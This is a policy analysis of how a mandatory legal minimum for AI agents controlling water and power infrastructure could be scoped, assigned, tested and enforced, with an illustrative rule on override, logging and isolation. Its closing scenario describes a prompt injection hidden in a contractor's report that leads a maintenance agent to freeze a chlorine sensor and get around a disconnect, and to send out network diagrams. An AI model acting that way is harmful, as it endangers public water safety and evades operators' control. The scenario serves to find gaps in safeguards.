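**A common legal floor.** Supporters of a mandate across all sectors want AI in power and transport to face scrutiny similar to that in aviation and nuclear power. HSToday's *Critical infrastructure and the AI control problem* calls for standards, reporting requirements and compliance regimes, with clear records so that institutions learn from each failure. Pendleton and colleagues want safeguards in place before operators build AI so deeply into their systems that changing course becomes too expensive. A common floor would cover sectors with weak regulators, such as water. But it would have to suit both chlorine dosing and grid control,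 which give staff very different amounts of time to respond.

**Existing sector regulators only.** Supporters of this position would leave requirements to each sector's current regulator because water engineers and grid engineers worry about different failures. They can also point to duplication. The Congressional Research Service describes three federal cybersecurity rules, two of them still proposals, that could all apply to one pipeline facility at a port. After an attack, the company might have to notify the Coast Guard "without delay" under one rule and report to CISA under the other two, within 24 hours for one and 72 hours for the other. A separate law for AI agents could add a fourth reporting requirement.

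The water industry accepts some regulation. AWWA objected that the EPA had bypassed the process Congress created, and called for a collaborative approach. It supports H.R. 2594, which would have an organisation made up largely of water utilities write binding cybersecurity requirements for the EPA to approve, an arrangement similar to the electricity industry's. A rival bill from Senators Adam Schiff and Amy Klobuchar would give the authority to the EPA itself, with an extra $300 million a year for water systems. Neither bill had advanced by late August 2026. Until one passes, agents left to the existing water regulator would mostly be subject to voluntary checks.

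**One alternative is to keep standards voluntary until the technology settles.** Denbow opposes pipeline mandates on the grounds that attackers adapt faster than regulators, an argument that applies at least as well to AI. Rivera adds that businesses need room to innovate, and President Trump's June 2026 executive order reflects a similar view. Yet Rivera also advises giving every agent a distinct identity, limiting its access, keeping records of its actions, making access quick to revoke, and requiring human approval for major changes. For utilities, he adds controlled interfaces and tested recovery plans. His advice is very close to the three safeguards, so the disagreement is almost entirely about whether they should be mandatory.

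The concern that rules will become obsolete applies most to detailed technical measures, as TSA's first directives showed. It applies much less to a requirement that staff be able to disconnect an agent and run the plant without it, because that would make sense for any model. Waiting for the technology to settle could also delay mandatory rules indefinitely, and AI models are changing faster now than when the pipeline industry made the same argument for waiting.

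**Liability and insurance.** Some legal scholars would rather make companies pay for the harm they cause and let them decide how to prevent it. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has argued for holding AI developers strictly liable, which means an injured person would not have to prove carelessness. He would also require insurance and allow punitive damages for risks too large to insure. An insurer could charge a utility less for having a tested way to disconnect an agent, and could change its terms faster than a legislature can amend a statute.

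The economist Steven Shavell argued in 1984 that liability works well when companies know more about their risks than regulators do, and badly when they cannot pay for the harm or are likely to escape a lawsuit. Utilities usually know their own plants best, but a small one could not pay for a mass poisoning, and many are public bodies whose damages are capped by state law. Victims may also struggle to prove what an agent did, so even a system that relied on lawsuits would need compulsory logs. Insurers price risks from past claims, and agents in control of infrastructure have produced hardly any.

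The closest official support for barring LLM agents from control altogether comes from two groups. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise using LLM-based agents only for low-risk tasks, and CISA and its partners say LLMs should almost certainly not make safety decisions. Neither group asks for a legal ban. Sharma and Pursiainen reject an all-or-nothing choice and want the limits on autonomy to vary with the task.

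A ban on LLMs writing to physical equipment would disrupt little today, because few LLMs do this, and an inspector could check compliance by looking at which accounts have write access. A legislature could also lift the ban later for particular uses. Its weakness is that it restricts only direct access, so a plant would comply even if its control-room staff spent all night entering whatever doses the LLM recommended.

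## How a mandatory minimum could be written and enforced

A rule that lets agents control equipment under conditions takes more drafting than a one-sentence ban on LLMs sending commands to equipment, because it must specify which agents it covers, who has to comply and what counts as proof of compliance.

### Which agents the rule covers

A drafter could define the scope by sector, by an agent's power to change equipment, or by the worst credible consequence of its failure. The choice affects which of three agents at the water utility would be covered. The scheduling assistant drafts staff rosters and the maintenance calendar and has no access to the controls. The set-point agent adjusts the chlorine dose. The maintenance agent reads contractors' reports and holds control-system credentials to recalibrate sensors and update controllers.

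| Scope test | Scheduling assistant | Set-point agent | Maintenance agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sector | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Power to change equipment | Not covered | Covered | Covered, if the test looks at its credentials and not its job |
| Worst credible consequence | Arguable | Covered | Covered, if the assessor considers hijacking |

The sector test is the easiest to apply, since a company knows whether it supplies water, but it covers far too much. SB 1011, a 2026 California bill on AI in electricity and gas companies, combined a sector test with a broad definition of AI. According to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 1011* (2026), the California Chamber of Commerce objected that the bill would probably cover power-plant controls and outage management systems that utilities have used for decades.

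A consequence test matches the purpose of the law more closely. It might even cover the scheduling assistant, which could send both chlorine pumps for repair on the same day. Its weakness is that it depends on predicting the worst case, and the company with the most to gain from a low rating usually makes that prediction, as Boeing did with the 737 MAX.

The EU's experience shows how a consequence test can be narrowed. According to the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, an AI system can count as a safety component if its purpose is to prevent harm or if its failure would endanger people or property. For infrastructure, however, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) focus on whether the system protects the infrastructure, and exclude systems that only optimise cost or efficiency. That strengthens the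 argument that a dosing agent is exempt, especially if its vendor markets it as a way to save chlorine. The Commission also excludes a system that forecasts grid imbalances, while accepting that the system's errors could affect grid stability.

The draft would narrow the scope further in two other ways. A regulator should consider whether a backup system could prevent the harm, so a utility with a good backup might be exempt from the law that would have required it to keep that backup. The duties also apply only to companies that a member state has designated as critical, so the same AI system falls outside the rule at a company without that designation, as the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) points out. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) acknowledge that the guidelines are not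 binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The power test is the best trigger for a minimum standard. An inspector can apply it by reading the list of accounts and checking whether any of the agent's accounts can change a pump, valve, dose, alarm limit or controller program. The test should count indirect power, such as the ability to instruct another agent or reset a password, and it should exclude fixed control loops. That exclusion would answer most of the Chamber's objection. The test would still miss the double-booked pumps, but a supervisor can check a calendar before anyone acts on it.

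The duties can then be stricter where the consequences are more serious. DeBardeleben argues that the case for trusting an agent must be stronger the more the agent can change and the harder those changes are to undo. A drafter might require prior approval only for the actions that are hardest to undo.

### Who has to comply

The infrastructure operator, the vendor that sells the agent and the developer of the underlying model each control something the others cannot, so the law could place duties on any of them.

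| Party | What it can do | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure operator | Cut the agent's connection, run the fallback, keep the log, train staff | Inspect the model or prevent changes to it |
| Vendor | Build in a disconnect and a separate identity for the agent, announce model changes | Make sure the plant has enough staff and a working fallback |
| Model developer | Label versions, keep old ones available, stop the model everywhere | See the physical state of the plant |

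The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners divide their advice similarly. They address secure design mainly to developers, and deployment and operation mainly to vendors and the organisations that use the agents.

The main duty should fall on the infrastructure operator, because only it can disconnect the agent locally and keep the plant running. If all three shared one general duty, each could blame the others after an accident. But the operator cannot comply if the product has no usable disconnect or does not show its model version. The draft EU guidelines note that a critical company can demand compliance in its purchase contract without revealing its designation. That helps a large buyer more than a small town, so the law should forbid vendors from selling an agent for controlling equipment unless the buyer can disconnect it, identify its commands and see which model version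 it uses.

Developers need fewer duties for this purpose. They should give each version a stable label and warn customers before retiring it. A state legislature could impose these requirements indirectly, through the vendor's duties, which would reduce the risk of conflict with federal law. The AI Kill Switch Act would regulate the largest developers directly, but its shutdown power would not prepare a plant for an AI shutdown.

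### A statute, sector rules or a deadline for regulators

A statute covering all critical infrastructure would include sectors with weak regulators, but it could not sensibly set one response time for both chlorine tanks and electrical grids. Sector regulators can set more suitable response times, though some lack the authority or staff to act.

A legislature can combine the two by ordering regulators to write the detailed rules by a certain date. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues observe in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) that a statute can create a duty while leaving its operation to later rules. As introduced in February 2026, California's SB 1011 required utilities to let qualified staff override or modify an automated system's output (California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications, *SB 1011*, 2026). By May, the bill instead ordered the California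 Public Utilities Commission to adopt standards by 1 January 2028 (GovBuddy, *SB 1011*, 2026).

The change let the commission treat different uses differently, but it removed some of the bill's most useful wording. The May amendment deleted requirements that reviewers have relevant expertise, enough time and information, and authority to reject an output without being penalized. It also deleted a ban on workflows and performance targets that make rejection impractical. Opponents argued that the commission was not equipped to regulate AI models, and the Senate Appropriations Committee expected the work to cost the commission high hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. The bill's author, Senator McNerney, had it moved to the inactive file on 28 May.

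Regulators can also miss deadlines, so a statute can include a default that takes effect if they do. In 1984, Congress banned the land disposal of untreated hazardous waste from set dates unless the Environmental Protection Agency had written treatment standards by then, and the agency largely kept to the schedule. A law on agents could set a basic standard for disconnection, logging and isolation that applied until the sector's regulator replaced it with a more suitable one.

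### What counts as proof

The cheapest method is self-declaration. Under the EU's AI Act, a provider that claims an exemption from high-risk status, such as the one for narrow procedural tasks, must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database. Authorities can reclassify the system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules. Self-declaration works reasonably well for establishing which agents a utility has, because an inspector can check the declaration against the list of accounts, but it is poor evidence that a disconnect works.

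Independent assessors have less reason than the company itself to report a favorable result, although that company often pays them. California's SB 813, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, creates a voluntary framework for such assessors. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, says assessors must have suitable expertise, use credible methods and stay independent of the companies they assess. Even assessors who meet these requirements may miss a faulty switch if they only read policies.

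Requiring approval before use gives a regulator the most control, but it is slow and needs expert staff. Aviation regulators ended up delegating much of the work to manufacturers. Approval works better for stable equipment that many utilities buy, such as a gateway that passes an agent's commands to the controllers, than for a model that changes often.

Live tests provide the most direct evidence, but a few successes prove little about reliability. If a disconnect works in all of *n* independent tests, the highest failure rate consistent with that record, at 95 per cent confidence, is

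*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

After 12 successful tests, the true failure rate could still be as high as 22 per cent. If 500 utilities with the same gateway each reported two successful tests, this upper limit would fall to about 0.3 per cent. Each utility still has to run its own tests, because pooled results don't measure the reliability of one site's wiring or staff.

A sensible rule would use self-declaration to find the agents, approval for common equipment, and live tests at each site. DeBardeleben argues that the process that proposes an action should not be its only approver and auditor. By the same reasoning, vendors should not be the only people testing their own disconnects.

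### When the model changes

When a vendor updates its model, someone has to check that the isolation and override equipment still suits the new version. Carlucci and colleagues list as one hazard a mismatch between the safeguards and the deployed model's actual abilities or autonomy. A rule could require the same short check after any change to the model, its standing instructions, its tools or its permissions. This would be simpler than the EU's approach to existing systems, which depends on whether a design change is "significant".

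For the set-point agent, the utility could run the past year's 8,760 hourly decisions through the new version and flag every case where the old and new versions' doses differed by more than 0.1 milligrams per litre. If 2 per cent were flagged, an engineer could read the roughly 175 cases in about six hours, at two minutes each. Because an LLM's answers vary randomly, the engineer should first run the old version twice to see how often its own answers differ.

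The new version could then run for two weeks without control of the pump before controlling it within a narrow range. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend this kind of phased deployment, along with a way to return to an earlier version. If a security flaw makes an update urgent, the utility could install it at once and limit the agent to giving advice until the checks are complete.

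### Small utilities

The Southern California Public Power Authority objected that SB 1011 would make every publicly owned electricity utility adopt an AI policy, including utilities that use no AI. A power test avoids this because a utility with no covered agent would only have to declare that it has none.

Exempting small utilities that do use agents is harder to justify. A hijacked agent endangers fewer people in a small town, but each household faces the same danger. The law could instead reduce the cost of compliance. If 300 utilities bought a standard gateway that cost $600,000 to test, each would pay $2,000 for the test. States could lend small utilities trained testers and give them an extra year to comply. A utility that still could not afford the safeguards could use an agent that only gives advice.

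### Penalties, exemptions and incident reports

A fine deters only if ignoring the rule costs more than following it. Suppose the basic safeguards cost $10,000 a year and an inspector visits every five years. A utility that ignores the rule saves $50,000 between visits. If the inspector misses the violation half the time, the fine has to exceed $100,000 to deter the utility.

Governments differ widely on penalties. Violating an order of California's utilities commission is already a crime, so SB 1011 would have made some breaches of its standards criminal. Japan's 2025 AI law relies on guidance, requests for information and public disclosure, without penalties for private companies, according to Prabhakar and colleagues. Customers may pay a public utility's fine through their bills. Suspending an agent's access to equipment until the utility passes the tests is a better first response, because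 it removes the danger and ends the utility's savings from using the agent. Fines would still be necessary for falsifying logs and obstructing tests.

Exemptions should be few and should expire. The law could give utilities a year to bring existing agents into compliance. Any other exemption should name the agent, the clause it does not meet and the manager who accepted the risk, and should lapse after 12 months. Staff need no exemption to exceed the agent's limits by hand in an emergency, since those limits apply only to the agent.

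Reporting duties fail when nobody knows what an "AI incident" is. The law could instead list events that staff can recognise:

- an agent's command contributed to a breach of a legal limit;
- an agent reached equipment outside its permissions;
- staff disconnected an agent because they thought it unsafe;
- the disconnect, the log or an isolation barrier failed.

The utility could send one agency a short notice within 24 hours and an explanation within 30 days. That agency would forward both to any others that needed them. Staff who report their own honest mistakes should have protection like that which pilots have.

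### Keeping the rule current

The EU wrote the start date of its duties for high-risk AI systems into the AI Act, so it had to pass another law to move that date. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that the amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original date. The change rewarded only the companies that had waited to prepare.

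A legislature could put lasting duties in the statute, such as keeping the plant operable without the agent, and put response times and log fields in a schedule that the regulator can amend. The regulator should have to review the schedule every two years and publish its reasons for changing or keeping it. The old schedule should stay in force until a new one replaces it, so that a late review doesn't leave a gap.

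### Where the safeguards conflict

Many small water plants have nobody on site at night, so staff may need to disconnect an agent remotely, which seems to require the kind of inbound connection that isolation forbids. One solution is a separate link that can carry only a permit for the agent to continue. The gateway accepts the agent's commands while the permit is valid, and the duty centre renews it every 10 minutes. If staff withhold the renewal, the agent loses access within 10 minutes. An attacker who blocks the link can only force the plant onto its fallback. An attacker who forges permits can keep the agent connected but cannot give it new powers, and someone can still drive to the plant and use the switch. Where harm could occur within 10 minutes, the plant needs automatic protection instead.

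Exporting logs creates a path out of the plant. A one-way link can send them to an office server without letting anything back in, and the utility can keep the full records. If the agent runs in a vendor's cloud, some of the logs are created outside the plant. The utility should combine the two sets of logs on the office side, because importing the vendor's logs into the control network would require a path back in.

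Disconnection can also remove something the site depends on. The first draft of the Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025) would have required deployers to consider the disruption a full shutdown might cause and to test a plan for running the facility without the AI, but the test did not have to succeed before the AI took control. A stricter rule would forbid a utility from giving an agent any essential function until the fallback had performed that function in a test. This would include functions that are easy to overlook, such as leak detection. If the dosing agent has become the only software monitoring for leaks, disconnecting it leaves the utility without leak alarms. The utility could keep the old alarms running or let staff remove the agent's control without cutting off its data.

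### An illustrative floor for one water utility

The draft below is an illustration and not legal text. Engineers would have to check its numbers against a real plant.

A mandatory minimum for water utilities could cover any AI agent able to change a pump, valve, dose, sensor, alarm or controller program, directly or through other software. The utility must pass tests of override, logging and isolation before giving an agent this power, and must repeat the isolation test after any change to the agent's model, instructions, tools or permissions. For override, one person on duty must be able to end every agent's access to the plant's equipment within one minute, without help from the agent or its vendor, and the plant must then keep chlorine within legal limits for 24 hours without any agent. Twice a year, without warning the shift, an independent tester orders a disconnection, times it, confirms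 that the agent's commands no longer work, and checks the chlorine readings for the next 24 hours. For logging, a program that no agent can alter must record each command before passing it on, with the time, the agent, its model version, its inputs and its permission, and then record the equipment's response. The utility must keep these records for five years and review them after any rejected command, disconnection or breach of a limit. To test the log, the tester picks 30 changes made by agents from the plant's separate database of readings, and the utility must produce the complete record of each within one working day. The tester then switches off the log and confirms that the plant refuses the agent's next command. For isolation, an agent may reach only the equipment and settings on a written list, and a fixed program must reject any value outside limits set by a qualified engineer.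 No agent may change that program, its limits, the log or a protection system. Using the agent's own credentials on equipment that the utility has first made safe, the tester sends a dangerous dose, tries to reach an unlisted controller, and tries to alter the log and the chlorine cut-off, and every attempt must fail.

The sample is 30 records because a much smaller one could easily miss gaps. If a tenth of the records were missing, a sample of five would include none of the missing ones 59 per cent of the time, compared with about 4 per cent for a sample of 30.

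Suppose the set-point agent misreads a report at 2 a.m. and tries to cut the chlorine set point from 0.8 to 0.1 milligrams per litre. Under the limits described earlier, the set-point checker rejects the change and the water stays safe. The log keeps the request and the report, so staff can find the mistake in the morning.

If the engineer had set the limits wrongly and the change went through, the outcome would again depend on how much water the tank held. With eight hours' supply, the chlorine level would take about 15.6 hours to fall to the legal minimum of 0.2, which leaves staff plenty of time. With half an hour's supply, staff who need an hour to respond to the low-chlorine alarm would be about 19 minutes too late. The override test would not reveal this, because it starts timing when the tester orders the disconnection and so excludes the time staff take to notice a problem. The draft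 would also allow a series of small cuts that was unsafe only after a storm, unless the engineer had set a limit for storms.

The hijacked maintenance agent is harder to stop. Suppose an attacker hides instructions in a contractor's report, and the agent follows them. It tries to disable the high-chlorine cut-off but fails because of the isolation clause. It then tries to load a new program onto a pump controller, which also fails if the written list of permitted actions leaves out program changes. Finally, it puts the main chlorine sensor into calibration mode, which freezes the reading at 0.79. The draft allows this because calibrating sensors is part of the agent's job.

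The controller's chlorine reading now stays slightly below the set point of 0.80, however much it adds, so it gradually raises the dose. Eventually the cut-off, which has its own sensor, stops the pump. That prevents an overdose but leaves the water without new chlorine. Disconnecting the agent does not help, because the sensor stays in calibration mode and the fallback relies on the same false reading. The plant could have passed its override test a week earlier, when the sensor was working.

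With the log, investigators could find the report quickly and warn other utilities that use the same contractor. To prevent the failure, the draft would need to require either that the fallback use a sensor no agent can change or that disconnecting the agent return every sensor it has changed to normal service.

The draft would also miss a hijacked agent that emailed the plant's network diagrams to the attacker. The agent would have sent no command to any equipment, so the logging clause would not require a record of what it did. To cover this, the draft would need another clause on what agents may read and where they may send it.
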